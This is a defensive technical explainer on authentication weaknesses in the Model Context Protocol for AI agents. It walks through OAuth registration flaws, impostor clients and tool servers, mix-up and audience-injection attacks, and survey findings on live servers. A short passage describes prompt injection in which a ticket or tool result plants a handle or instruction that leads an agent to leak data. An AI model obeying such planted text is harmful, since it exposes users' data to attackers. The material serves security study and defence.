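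According to the NSA, an attacker with a stolen session can impersonate the client and send malicious prompts without detection. A GitHub security advisory describes an attack on servers built with MCP's official Ruby software kit, in which the attacker took over a victim's data stream and received all the tool responses meant for the victim. MCP's guidance at the time recommended tying session IDs to users, but only a few of the ten official kits, including those for C# and Go, did so.

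### State handles since July 2026

Some tools still need to remember things between requests. Under the new rules, proposed in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the server creates a state handle, a string that stands for something like a shopping basket or an open browser window. It returns the handle in a tool result, and the model includes it in later requests.

Suppose Ana and Ben both have accounts with the same travel-booking server. Ana's agent starts a booking and receives a handle for it. Ben finds the handle in a shared transcript and has his agent send it to the server with his own token. The token passes every check because Ben is a legitimate user. If the server then looks up the booking by its handle alone, Ben can change or cancel Ana's trip.

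The Model Context Protocol forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends generating random, unguessable handles and storing each one with its owner's user ID. The server should take the user ID from the verified token and never from anything else the client sends. In the example, the server would search for Ana's booking under Ben's ID and find nothing.

This protects Ana from other users, but not from a thief who has both her token and the handle, because the server would read Ana's ID from the stolen token and find the booking. Ana's agents also share her user ID, so a compromised agent could use a handle that another had created.

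Long tasks raise the same question of ownership. An optional MCP extension lets a server return a handle for a long task, which the client uses to check progress or supply more information. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, points out that without sessions the server has to tie each task to an identity rather than a connection. Otherwise, someone with another user's task handle might collect the results.

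### Can handles leak through the model?

Critics of the change argue that it exposes handles to more people and programs than session IDs were exposed to. Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, notes that session IDs travelled in headers that the model never received. A handle is part of the conversation, and people copy conversations into support tickets, chat messages and shared transcripts. Pik's employer, Backslash Security, sells software for monitoring agents on users' computers, where it says these leaks occur.

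An attacker can also try to get a handle through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. For example, a support ticket might contain an instruction to post the current browser handle in a public comment. Kale warns that attackers can also plant a handle for the model to use. In Pik's example, a malicious tool result gives the model the ID of a task that the attacker controls. The model uses that ID from then on, so the agent might send the user's data to the attacker's task.

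How serious this is depends on what the server checks. Pik's claim that whoever has the handle can gain access is true only of servers that break MCP's rule against treating handles as credentials. A server that ties handles to users would refuse a leaked handle used from another account. It would also refuse a planted one, because the victim's token would not match the attacker's account. An attacker would need some other way in, such as a task they had deliberately shared with the victim.

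Session IDs were not a safe alternative either, because few of the official kits tied them to users. Akamai credits the July revision with ending session hijacking at the protocol level, but warns that developers now have to protect stored state themselves. The Agentic AI Foundation sees an advantage in the change, because auditors as well as the model can see state that passes through the conversation. Leaks are a real risk, but where the handle travels matters less than whether the server checks who is calling.

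Pik also advises giving handles an expiry date. Without one, a handle can outlast many access tokens and still work after an employee has left, if the server never checks who is using it.

### Records that cannot tell callers apart

When a server cannot distinguish its callers, its logs don't show which caller made a request. In the Drift case, the attackers' requests used Drift's own access, so Larsen and colleagues told companies to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user". To separate the attackers' requests from Drift's, investigators relied on network addresses and on the software names sent with the requests, including "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". More careful attackers could have changed those names.

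Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from the remaining logs, even though the attackers had deleted their export job. But it learned of the theft only on 23 August, six days after the export. Zscaler got its first alert a week after the thefts had ended, when Salesforce warned it that unauthorised network addresses were using its Drift token.

Caller identity confusion makes requests even harder to trace. If a stranger posts through the Slack server, Slack records a message from the server's usual account. The tool server could record where the request came from, but the NSA found that many MCP servers keep no logs or only minimal ones. The NSA recommends logs that link a sequence of actions across sessions and include information about each request's source.

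According to Model Context Protocol, a tool server that breaks MCP's rules by forwarding a client's token to another service may also be unable to tell its clients apart, and the other service's logs may show the wrong source.

Poor records also make it harder to respond. Revoking a shared credential to block one suspicious caller also cuts off everyone else who depends on it. A user who denies requesting a payment cannot prove it from a log that shows only a valid token.

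## How does an authorization server know which client is asking for a token?

A tool server that checks every token correctly still depends on the authorization server to issue each one to the right client. An attacker who tricks the authorization server into issuing a token does not need to steal one. The issued token has a genuine signature, the right audience and a valid expiry time, so it passes all the tool server's checks.

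An authorization server can't issue a token until it knows what name to show the user on the approval page and where to send the one-time code once the user agrees. It learns both through client registration. An August 2025 example from Model Context Protocol describes a malicious client that claims to be Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop assistant. Users who see that name may approve the request and give a stranger access to their account.

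A client's return address can be better evidence of its identity than its name. If the authorization server sends the authorization code to `https://app.example.com/callback`, only whoever controls app.example.com should receive it. A client that receives its codes at a web address therefore shows that it controls that address, even if it has no password. This identifies the client only if the address on record belongs to it, and the three registration methods in MCP differ in who records that address.

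### Registration in advance

In the oldest method, a developer or administrator registers the client's name and return addresses with the authorization server. The server issues a client ID, sometimes with a secret that works like a password. The client's maker builds the ID and any secret into the software, or the user types them into its settings. When the client starts a login, the server looks up the ID and checks that the requested return address is registered.

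This proves that someone with permission to register clients vouched for the details. If the client has a secret and keeps it safe, the secret also shows that the program collecting the token is the registered one.

Registration in advance works for a company that connects a few approved assistants to its own file store, but not for a user who pastes the address of an unfamiliar tool server into an assistant, because the assistant's maker cannot have registered with every authorization server. The engineer Kenton Varda, quoted in Willison (2025), notes that OAuth was designed on the assumption that developers knew in advance which service their client would use, but agents do not know this.

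### Dynamic registration

Dynamic registration lets a client register itself by sending its name and return addresses to a public web address at the authorization server, which replies with a new client ID. No person has to approve the registration. According to Varda, practically nobody had implemented this standard before MCP adopted it.

The exchange proves only that someone sent those details. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that open registration creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer or organisation.

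It also clutters the authorization server's records. Each copy of an assistant typically gets its own client ID, so an administrator may see hundreds or thousands of entries for one product. An attacker can fill the database with more entries.

The July 2026 revision of MCP deprecated dynamic registration but kept it for authorization servers that do not support the newer method. It also requires clients to declare whether they are web applications or native applications (programs that run on the user's device). DeCock's *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate* shows how an authorization server can use this declaration to reject web clients whose return address does not use HTTPS, and to allow native clients to use unencrypted HTTP only for addresses on the user's own computer. These checks catch some mistakes, but an attacker with an ordinary HTTPS website can pass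 them by declaring a web application.

### How a falsely named client gets a valid token

Suppose the login system for a company's file store lets anyone register a client. An attacker registers one under the name of the company's usual assistant, with a return address on the attacker's own website. The attacker then sends an employee a login link that contains the new client ID and requests only `files:read`.

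The link leads to the company's real login page. The employee logs in, sees a familiar name on a request for permission to read files, and agrees. The authorization server sends the one-time code to the attacker's website, and the attacker exchanges it for an access token.

The token may last only five minutes and permit only reading, but that is long enough to copy the 100 documents in the board folder. If the authorization server also issues a refresh token, the attacker can keep renewing access. Rotation will not expose the attacker, because nobody else holds the same refresh token. The access token contains the attacker's own client ID, but an administrator would have to spot it among the other entries for the same assistant.

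*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in a live server that lets AI coding tools look up application errors. The server accepted a registration with any return address. The attack still works only if a victim follows the link and approves the request.

### Metadata documents

MCP now recommends metadata documents for clients and servers with no previous relationship. The client's maker publishes a short file on the web, and the file's address serves as the client ID. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets out how a login then works:

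1. The client sends the file's address to the authorization server as its client ID.
2. The authorization server fetches the file and checks that the client ID inside it matches the address exactly.
3. It checks that the requested return address is on the file's list.
4. It shows the user the client's name and, if the user agrees, sends the code to the return address.

The check proves that whoever controls the web address published those details, but not that the program starting the login belongs to the publisher, because anyone can send a public web address as their client ID. If the file allows codes to be returned only to web addresses, an impostor gains little, since the code goes to the real client.

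An attacker can still publish a file on their own domain and put "Claude Desktop" in the name field. Parecki and Smith (2026), in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, a draft internet standard, warn that clients supply their own names and logos, and recommend also showing the user the domain in the client ID. They suggest other precautions an authorization server could take, such as checking how recently the domain was registered or showing an extra warning to the first 100 users of a new client.

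The MCP proposal that introduced metadata documents lets each server choose its policy. Model Context Protocol describes open servers, which accept any HTTPS address as a client ID, and protected servers, which accept only trusted domains or particular clients. A protected server would refuse the false Claude Desktop, while an open server would rely on the user to notice the wrong domain.

Metadata documents therefore improve on dynamic registration mainly by giving the authorization server a domain to judge. But the client's identity is then only as secure as that domain. If the owner lets the domain expire, whoever takes it over can publish a new metadata document at the same address and assume the client's identity.

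An MCP client should use registration details arranged in advance if it has them, then try a metadata document, then dynamic registration. If none of these works, it should ask the user to enter the details. An attacker can ignore this order and go straight to dynamic registration for as long as the authorization server offers it.

### Why a desktop client cannot keep a secret

A company can keep a web application's secret on its own servers, but a desktop assistant runs on its users' computers. If every copy contains the same secret, anyone who downloads the assistant can extract it, so desktop assistants are public clients.

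Dynamic registration can give each copy of a client a separate secret. That lets the authorization server recognise a copy when it returns, but not identify who made it. Metadata documents cannot contain a shared secret, because anyone can read them.

Public clients rely on PKCE, in which the client first sends only the hash of a random string and later sends the string itself. Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal (2015) designed it in *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* to stop attackers who intercept the one-time code on its way back to the client.

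PKCE works only if the authorization server requires it. The standard also has a weaker "plain" option, in which the client sends the string itself in its first request instead of a hash. Anyone who sees that request and later intercepts the code can then redeem it. MCP requires clients to use the hashed version whenever they technically can.

PKCE does not identify who made the program that started the login, even when both sides implement it correctly. In the file-store attack, the attacker can put the hash of their own random string in the link and later present the string along with the code. The PKCE check then passes because the attacker who presents the code also prepared the login.

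### Signing with a private key

A client that can protect a private key can better identify itself by signing a short statement with that key when it requests a token. The client publishes the matching public key in its metadata document, or at an address given there, and the authorization server uses the public key to check the signature. Someone who copies the client ID and the public key still cannot produce the signature.

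This suits web-hosted clients, whose makers can keep the private key on their own servers. An agent that runs without a user present can prove its identity in a similar way using a workload identity, a verifiable name for a running program.

The client's document states which authentication methods the client supports. If the document lists signing and the authorization server supports it, Parecki and Smith's draft requires the server to demand a signature. If the document lists no method, the server must assume that the client does not authenticate. MCP's sample document sets the method to "none", so a developer who copies it unchanged gets a client that does not use a key to prove its identity.

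The signature also protects only the issuing of the token. If the authorization server then issues a bearer token, anyone who copies it can replay it without the private key.

In the scheme that Model Context Protocol outlined in 2025, a desktop assistant can have its maker's service vouch for it. The user logs in to the service, the service signs a short-lived statement vouching for the client, and the assistant includes that statement in its request for a token. An impostor would have to break into the maker's service or get through its login process.

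But a user's login does not by itself show that the user's software is genuine. A malicious program might persuade the user to log in to the maker's service and obtain its own statement. The operating system could provide stronger protection by attesting that the program is legitimate and unmodified. MCP described this as future work in 2025, and its July 2026 rules allow, but do not require, authorization servers to demand extra attestation.

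### How one desktop program can pose as another

Many desktop clients receive the one-time code at a localhost address, which refers to the user's own computer. The client opens a port, a numbered entry point for network traffic, and waits for the browser to deliver the code there. Any program on the computer can do the same.

A draft of the July 2026 Model Context Protocol rules explains how a malicious program can exploit this. The program opens a port and starts a login, giving the real assistant's metadata address as its client ID and its own port as the return address. The authorization server fetches the real assistant's metadata and shows the user the real assistant's name. If the user agrees, the browser delivers the authorization code to the malicious program.

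The check on return addresses does not prevent this. Authorization servers normally require an exact match, but they make an exception for port numbers on the user's own computer, because desktop programs often have to use whichever port is free. PKCE does not help either, since the malicious program started the login and has the random string.

The final rules require authorization servers to show the return address's hostname and recommend an extra warning if a client uses only localhost return addresses. But the real assistant and the impostor both use localhost, so the user sees the same hostname and warning for each. Showing the port number would not help much, because few users know which port to expect.

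The attacker must first get a malicious program onto the computer, which is harder than sending a link. Once there, the program may be able to steal the real assistant's token instead of impersonating the assistant. But impersonation works even if the assistant stores its tokens securely or isn't installed, as long as the user recognises the name and approves the request.

### A survey of 7,973 live servers

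Zhou and colleagues measured how MCP servers on the public internet handle authentication. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and found 28,715 candidates. They sent MCP's opening message to each candidate and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these and found that all but one were MCP servers.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
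|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

This survey covers servers that strangers can reach, whereas Huang and colleagues studied published code. The researchers looked at a random selection of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

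A separate scan in *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which includes servers that use fixed tokens or API keys instead of OAuth. *Exposed by Design* also found 687 tools that could run commands without requiring authentication, across a pool of 640 servers.

### How the researchers tested 119 servers

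Zhou and colleagues then looked for flaws in servers that did use OAuth. Registering by hand would have taken too long, so they considered only the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic registration. They removed 387 duplicates and 32 servers that needed no authentication. They could not test another 573, of which 316 had strict company access controls, 207 had connection or other failures, and 50 did not support dynamic registration despite advertising it. Seven more sent a reply without waiting for the user, which left 119 servers.

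The researchers connected to these servers with the coding assistant VS Code Copilot and recorded the traffic. Their software matched each login request with the reply and the token request that followed, then looked for missing or weak protections. It also tested whether the server would accept altered requests, such as those with an attacker's return address, an unregistered client ID, no PKCE or a code the client had already used. The researchers inspected the approval pages by hand, using their own accounts, and did not take over anyone else's.

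The software raised 379 alerts. Manual checks confirmed 325 and rejected 54 as false positives. In 43 of the false positives, the software had stopped following a chain of redirects after five steps, so it missed a later check. In the other 11, it had mistaken unrelated logins for the one under test. The researchers also found one flaw the software had missed, but they had no complete list of flaws to compare its results with.

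### What they found

All 119 servers had at least one confirmed flaw, and 115 (96.6%) had a flaw in dynamic registration. The researchers sorted the flaws into nine types:

| Flaw | Servers | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any return address at registration | 114 | 95.8% |
| Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 | 10.1% |
| Lets the client leave out PKCE or use the "plain" option | 81 | 68.1% |
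| Does not show the return address on the approval page | 72 | 60.5% |
| Accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
| Uses PKCE with the client, but not when logging in to another service for the user | 12 | 10.1% |
| Lets an attacker alter a return address hidden inside another login request | 7 | 5.9% |
| Accepts a one-time code more than once | 6 | 5.0% |
| Lacks an unpredictable value linking the login request to its reply | 3 | 2.5% |

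These counts add up to 335, ten more than the paper's total of 325. The paper does not explain the difference, but it is too small to affect the main pattern.

The researchers obtained nine CVE numbers, which identify security flaws in a public catalogue. Seven are for servers that accepted any return address at registration, and one is for the exposed customer database. The ninth is for a document workspace whose server accepted an altered return address and did not require PKCE. Checking the return address would have stopped this attack. Zhou and colleagues argue that the missing PKCE made the attack easier, but requiring PKCE alone would not have stopped it, because an attacker who writes the login link can include the hash of their own string.

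### How far the percentages reach

The 119 servers are a non-random sample of about 5% of the OAuth servers in the survey. All of them offered dynamic registration, so the 96.6% figure does not apply to the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise it. The 316 servers behind strict company controls may also be better protected than those that remained. The study dates from May 2026, before MCP deprecated dynamic registration, so it cannot show whether developers have since moved to metadata documents.

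The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, was accepting unfamiliar return addresses. This is close to how open registration is meant to work, since an authorization server that lets unknown web clients register has to accept such addresses. The finding is strong evidence against leaving registration open to everyone, but weaker evidence that the servers' developers were careless. The 81 servers that did not enforce hashed PKCE are a clearer case of poor implementation.

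The finding that every server had at least one flaw is close to an earlier result for ordinary OAuth providers. In a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, which Zhou and colleagues cite, 97 of 100 providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attempts to bypass or weaken PKCE succeeded against 43% of the providers that supported it. The MCP servers did worse on PKCE, although the two studies chose and tested their servers differently.

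## What happens when the agent does not know which server it is talking to?

When a client connects over HTTPS, it checks the tool server's certificate, which shows only that the client has reached a particular domain. If an employee adds a slide-design tool at `slides.example.net`, the certificate doesn't show that the domain's owner is honest or that the client's access token is meant for that server.

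### How a rogue server obtains a token for an honest one

Suppose the slide tool belongs to an attacker who wants the company's board documents. The company's file store is at `https://files.example.com`. The employee's assistant is genuine, but its developers left out one check.

1. The client sends the slide tool a request without a token. The slide tool refuses it, asks for the scope `files:read` and gives the address of its metadata document.
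2. The client fetches the document, which should describe the slide tool. Instead it gives files.example.com as the protected server and the company's real login system as the authorization server.
3. The client opens the company's login page and requests a token for files.example.com with the scope `files:read`.
4. The employee sees the real login page, the assistant's real name and a request to read files, and agrees.
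5. The login system issues a five-minute token with the file store as its audience.
6. The client sends the token to the server that refused its first request, which is the slide tool.
7. The slide tool replays the token at the file store and copies the board documents.

The token has the right issuer, audience and scope, so the file store accepts it. The slide tool could not have used a key-bound token.

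The missing check belongs in step 2. When a tool server refuses a request, its refusal may give the address of a metadata document. *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata* (Jones, Hunt and Parecki), the internet standard that MCP clients use to find authorization servers, requires the server address named in that document to be identical to the one the client originally contacted. Here the client contacted slides.example.net and the document names files.example.com, so the client must not use the document.

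Checking where the document came from would not be enough. The slide tool could give the address of the file store's own metadata document, which is accurate and comes from the right domain. The client would still obtain a token for the file store and send it to the slide tool.

MCP requires clients to follow this standard, but *Authorization Server Discovery* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) mentions validating the tool server's document only in a note on a diagram. A developer who relies on that page alone could miss the comparison.

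The exact match can also reject legitimate servers. MCP allows a tool server at `https://example.com/public/mcp` to publish its document at the root of the domain. If that document names `https://example.com` and the server's refusal points to it, the client has to stop because the two addresses differ. A draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the body that publishes internet standards, proposes changing the rule because the exact match limits where the standard can be used. A looser rule that still required the same domain would catch the slide tool, but it might not distinguish between tool servers that two customers of a hosting company run on the same domain.

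### What the audience check adds

An MCP client sends the authorization server the tool server's address in a parameter called a resource indicator, both when the user logs in and when the client requests the token. The authorization server can then make that address the token's audience.

This did not help in the example because the client copied the file store's address from the false document. If the client had used the address it was contacting, the token's audience would have been slides.example.net, and the file store would have refused the token.

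The audience check does stop a different attack, which Jones and colleagues describe. The slide tool's document correctly names slides.example.net, but lists the company's login system and asks for the file store's scope. The addresses match, so the client continues. If the login system ignores the resource indicator, it may issue a token that works at every server that trusts it, including the file store. If it instead sets the audience to slides.example.net, the slide tool cannot use the token anywhere else.

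| What the rogue server does | Does the address match stop it? | Does the audience check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the file store's address as its own | Yes | Only if the client requests a token for the address it contacted |
| Gives its own address but asks for the file store's scope | No | Yes, if the authorization server restricts the audience |
| Gives its own address and asks for access to its own tools | No | No, because the token is meant for the rogue server |

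According to the Model Context Protocol, resource indicators protect tokens only when the authorization server supports them. Clients must send the resource parameter either way, but they cannot reliably tell whether it had any effect. The IETF draft *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2026) explains that OAuth treats access tokens as opaque to the client, so a client cannot rely on reading the audience field.

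An authorization server can also publish a list of the tool servers it works with. A client that compared the two lists would find that the company's login system does not list the slide tool. The March draft notes that such lists become impractical for large services with many separate addresses. But a company with a dozen approved tool servers could maintain one.

### When the rogue server chooses the login page

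In MCP, the tool server specifies which authorization servers the client should use. If the tool server is legitimate, this is a protection, as the Agentic AI Foundation says, because the agent does not have to guess and cannot be tricked into using the wrong one. But a malicious tool server can send the client to an authorization server that the attacker runs, with a login page that looks like the company's.

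An employee who types a password into a false login server's page gives it to the attacker, who can use it long after any access token has expired. The false server could also relay everything between the employee and the real server without being noticed. Jones and colleagues recommend showing the user the login server's domain and supporting password managers and login methods that work only on the correct website. They say these measures reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

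A rogue tool server can also misuse the metadata before anyone logs in. The client fetches whatever address the metadata gives for the authorization server, and that address could be inside the company's private network. A client running on that network might then send requests to internal systems that the attacker cannot reach directly. The standard advises clients to block such addresses.

### The mix-up attack

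An attacker who runs an authorization server can also use a mix-up attack to get a token from an honest server without imitating its login page. Jones (2026), in *Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability*, credits *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (Fett, Küsters and Schmitz, 2016) with identifying the attack. That paper was the first extensive analysis of OAuth to use a mathematical model.

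Suppose the slide tool's metadata correctly gives its own address and names an authorization server at `https://auth.example.net`, which the attacker also controls. The client records that it is logging in at auth.example.net and opens the login page there. The page immediately redirects the browser to the company's real login system. The redirect URL contains the assistant's client ID and return address, the PKCE hash, and the random value that ties the reply to this login, but asks for access to the file store.

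The employee approves the request on the real login page, or is not asked if the login system has stored an earlier approval. The login system then sends a one-time code to the assistant's correct return address. Because the assistant has recorded this as a login at auth.example.net, it sends the code there, along with the secret string for PKCE. The attacker now has what it needs to get an access token from the company's login system.

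PKCE fails here because the client sends the attacker the secret string. Metadata documents make the attack easier to prepare, since the assistant uses the same public client ID at every authorization server. Requesting narrow scopes doesn't help either, because the attacker writes the request that reaches the company's login system and can ask for more than `files:read`, although the employee may notice.

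### The issuer check and its four cases

MCP adopted a defence against the mix-up attack in July 2026. An authorization server can include its issuer identifier, the web address that serves as its name, in the reply that carries the one-time code. The client records the issuer it expects before opening the login page, then compares it with the issuer in the reply before sending the code anywhere. In the example, the client has recorded auth.example.net but the reply names the company's login system, so the client discards the code.

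In another OAuth defence, the client uses a different return address for each authorization server. *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) rejects this defence for MCP because a client's metadata document is a fixed file and cannot list a return address for every authorization server the client may meet.

Authorization servers that include their issuer in replies must advertise this in their metadata. The client's action depends on the advertisement and on the reply:

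| Does the expected server advertise that it includes its issuer? | Does the reply include an issuer? | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continues only if the issuer matches |
| Yes | No | Rejects the reply |
| No | Yes | Continues only if the issuer matches |
| No | No | Continues |

In a mix-up attack, the attacker controls the expected server and will have it advertise "no". The client can still find the mismatch if the company's login system includes its issuer in replies. Otherwise, the last row applies and the client sends the code to the attacker. Model Context Protocol currently only recommends that authorization servers include their issuer, though it states that a later revision is expected to require this. Until then, even an up-to-date client is exposed if its user's login system leaves the issuer out.

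The comparison must be exact, so an extra slash at the end of the address counts as a mismatch. The client must also check the issuer in error replies. If the issuer is wrong, the client must not show the user the error message, because an attacker could have written it.

The check also depends on the client having recorded the correct issuer. Suppose an attacker runs auth.example.net, and the client fetches a metadata document from there that names the company's login system as the issuer but tells the client to redeem codes at auth.example.net. A client that accepts this document records the company's login system as the expected issuer. The login system's genuine reply then matches, and the client sends the code to the attacker. MCP therefore requires the client to reject a metadata document unless its issuer is identical to the one the client used to find the document. Lauber points out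 that the underlying standard already required this, but expects that some clients were not enforcing it.

### Cross-app attacks on 18 platforms

For years the mix-up attack was mostly a theoretical concern, because an ordinary website offers logins through a few well-known companies and an attacker would have to compromise one of them. *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, a 2025 USENIX Security study by Luo, Wang and colleagues, examines services where that isn't necessary. Integration platforms such as Microsoft Power Automate, Amazon Alexa and Google Home connect a user's accounts at many apps. Outside developers can add apps, and each app brings its own authorization server. The platform is the OAuth client, so an attacker can run one of the authorization servers it uses by publishing an app.

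In the main attack, the victim connects a malicious app, whose login page redirects the browser to an honest app's login page. The platform receives the honest app's authorization code and sends it to the malicious app. Redeeming the code usually requires a secret that the platform holds, so the attacker starts connecting the honest app to their own platform account and substitutes the stolen code. The platform redeems it and links the victim's account on the honest app to the attacker's platform account.

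A reverse version of the attack links the attacker's app account to the victim's platform account. The attacker then receives whatever the victim saves through that app.

The researchers collected 24 mainstream platforms and excluded six that were not open to outside developers. To test the other 18, they built COVScan, a tool that starts connecting two ordinary apps and swaps parts of the replies. If the platform accepts a reply that mixes the two apps, it does not track which app it is connecting to. The researchers then confirmed the findings by carrying out the attacks on their own accounts.

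Sixteen of the 18 platforms were vulnerable, 11 to the main attack and five to the reverse version. They were all eight virtual assistants, all four smart-home platforms and four of the six workflow services. On nine platforms, one click on a link was enough, and the attacker did not have to publish the malicious app. On Microsoft Power Automate, one click could give an attacker access to more than 50 Microsoft applications, including the victim's Outlook mail.

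The researchers chose prominent products from large companies, so the result does not show how common the problem is among smaller services. It also predates the researchers' work with the vendors on fixes. Still, it shows that experienced developers repeatedly overlooked the problem. Most of the apps gave the platform full permissions, so anyone who stole a connection effectively controlled the account. Narrower scopes would have limited the damage but not stopped the attack. Three of the platforms supported PKCE, which did not prevent either attack.

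### Return addresses or issuers?

Luo and colleagues recommend the defence that Lauber rejected for MCP, in which the platform gives each app its own return address and records which app the user chose. When a reply arrives, the platform checks that it came to the chosen app's address and stops if it did not. Zapier and IFTTT, the two platforms that resisted the attacks, already did this. Luo and colleagues consider the issuer check a poor fit for integration platforms because several apps can share one authorization server and many apps do not follow the relevant standards.

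The disagreement comes mostly from differences between the systems. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft that Luo co-wrote, accepts the issuer check as a substitute for separate return addresses only if the client looks up the authorization server's addresses from its issuer each time and has dropped an older OAuth method that delivers access tokens through the browser. A client that follows MCP's discovery rules works roughly this way, but a hosted agent service whose developers enter each tool's login addresses by hand needs separate return addresses.

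The draft lists agent services among the systems at risk because they often let the public contribute tools. Some also rely on an outside company to handle logins and store tokens for many customers. A malicious customer of that company could add a tool that steals access from another customer's users. In a follow-up study, *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking*, Luo, Wang and colleagues found such threats at eight of these providers. They report that Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, is among those that have adopted their fixes.

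### Audience injection

A client that signs statements with a private key gives authorization servers better evidence of its identity. But if the client does not check which server it is signing a statement for, a rogue authorization server can use that statement to impersonate the client. Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele of the University of Stuttgart call this attack audience injection.

Each signed statement has an audience field that names the authorization server that should accept it. Many standards allowed or encouraged clients to fill this field with the server's token endpoint, the address where clients collect tokens. The client learns this address from the server's own metadata, and a rogue server can list another server's address there.

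Würtele and colleagues describe the attack using an honest server at `honest.com` and a rogue one at `attacker.com`. The rogue server's metadata correctly lists `attacker.com` as the issuer but gives `https://honest.com/token` as the token endpoint. When the client proves its identity to the rogue server, it signs a statement that names `honest.com`'s address as the audience. The rogue server forwards the statement to `honest.com`, which accepts it as coming from the client.

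The client must send the statement to another address that the rogue server controls, such as the one for cancelling tokens. If it only tried to collect a token, its request would go straight to honest.com. The client must also use the same client ID and key with both servers.

None of the checks described so far prevents this. The rogue server gives its true issuer, so its metadata passes validation, and the attack does not depend on a login reply. Once the attacker can pose as the client, it can get new tokens from honest.com whenever it asks. It can also start a login in which a user approves the honest client and the attacker receives the token. Binding tokens to a key does not stop the attack either, because the attacker can have them bound to its own key.

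The client can fix this by putting only the authorization server's issuer in the audience field. The statement in the example would then name attacker.com, so honest.com would reject it. Using a separate key for each authorization server also works.

The Stuttgart researchers found the flaw while analysing OpenID Federation, a standard for establishing trust between organisations. They used a mathematical model of the web to try to prove that the protocol was secure, and looked for attacks where the proof failed. *Audience Injection* (Gehrke, 2026), the university's announcement, reports that the flaw also affected OpenID Connect, which websites use for logins through Google, Apple or Microsoft, and FAPI 2.0, which protects accounts at banks and health services. Norway's national health network was among the vulnerable systems.

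According to Jones, the researchers reported the flaw on 20 September 2024. Standards editors soon agreed on the remedy, and affected organisations updated their systems before the public learned of the flaw. The OpenID Foundation's *Notice of a Security Vulnerability* (2025) said that the foundation knew of no actual compromises. Correcting the written standards was much slower and was still unfinished in May 2026, 20 months after the report.

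The attack may be easier to prepare among agents than among banks. Jones notes that an attacker in a banking network would have had to register a bank or take control of one. Anyone can set up an MCP tool server with its own authorization server. An MCP client with a metadata document has the same client ID everywhere and, if it signs its statements, a single published key. With dynamic registration, the rogue server assigns the client ID and can copy the one the honest server uses. So far, this risk follows from the design, because the published findings concern other systems, and it does not affect desktop assistants that sign nothing.

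### Impostor tool servers

In the simplest attack, an attacker sets up a tool server with a convincing name, and the user chooses to connect to it. The attack does not rely on confusing one server with another. The server gives its own address, uses its own authorization server and issues the client a proper token for its own tools, so it passes every check in this section.

Suppose an employee connects the assistant to `files-example.com`, a fake copy of the company's file store, and asks it to save a draft of the board deck. The assistant sends the draft to the attacker. When the assistant later retrieves the deck, the server can return a version with altered figures. The attacker keeps whatever the assistant has sent, even after the token expires.

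An impostor can do more if the user gives it access to other accounts. A fake calendar assistant might ask for permission to read the user's mailbox, supposedly to find meeting invitations. If the user agrees, the mail provider treats the attacker's server as an approved client and issues it a token.

A case from September 2025 shows how little access an impostor needs. Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service, was secretly copying messages to an outsider. Postmark had not published the package. The first 15 versions worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 contained one extra line of code that added a hidden recipient to every email the agent sent.

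The package ran on users' computers and sent mail through Postmark's real servers with the users' credentials, so checking Postmark's certificate would have revealed nothing wrong. A credential limited to sending mail would have made no difference, because it would still have let the package add a hidden recipient. Replacing the credential every five minutes would not have helped either, as long as the package received each new one.

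### What registries and signed descriptions contribute

A registry is a public list where users and clients can look up tool servers. The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, lets publishers use a name based on a domain or GitHub account only after they prove they control that domain or account. A stranger therefore cannot list a server under a name based on Postmark's domain. This helps users who know which domain to expect, but a stranger can still publish a similar tool under their own name, and proving control of a name does not show that the server's code is not malicious.

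Some marketplaces also inspect tools before listing them. Luo and colleagues explain that an attacker can still get through because the marketplace doesn't control an app's servers, which can behave well during the inspection and change afterwards. The postmark-mcp package changed in much the same way after 15 harmless versions. Its users could at least have stayed on a version they had examined, but the user of a remote tool server cannot prevent its owner from changing the code. Some platforms also let developers share apps through a private link without any inspection.

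Tool servers can also publish signed metadata, in which another organisation can vouch for the server's details with its own digital signature. Ordinary metadata comes from the tool server itself, including the name that the client may show to the user, so an impostor can call itself the company file store. A company could sign the metadata of its approved tool servers and configure its assistants to refuse all others. The assistants would then reject the false store at files-example.com, because the attacker could not produce the company's signature.

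This works only if the client insists on a signature. The standard makes signed metadata optional and lets clients ignore it, so an impostor can omit the signature and most clients would have no reason to reject the metadata. Jones and colleagues also leave open how a client should decide which signers to trust. A company can decide that for its own staff, but a user who adds tools from the open web has no comparable authority to rely on. The signature also covers the server's description, such as its address, scopes and authorization servers, so a signed tool server can start copying its users' data without changing anything that was signed.

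## How does tying a token to a key stop a thief from using it?

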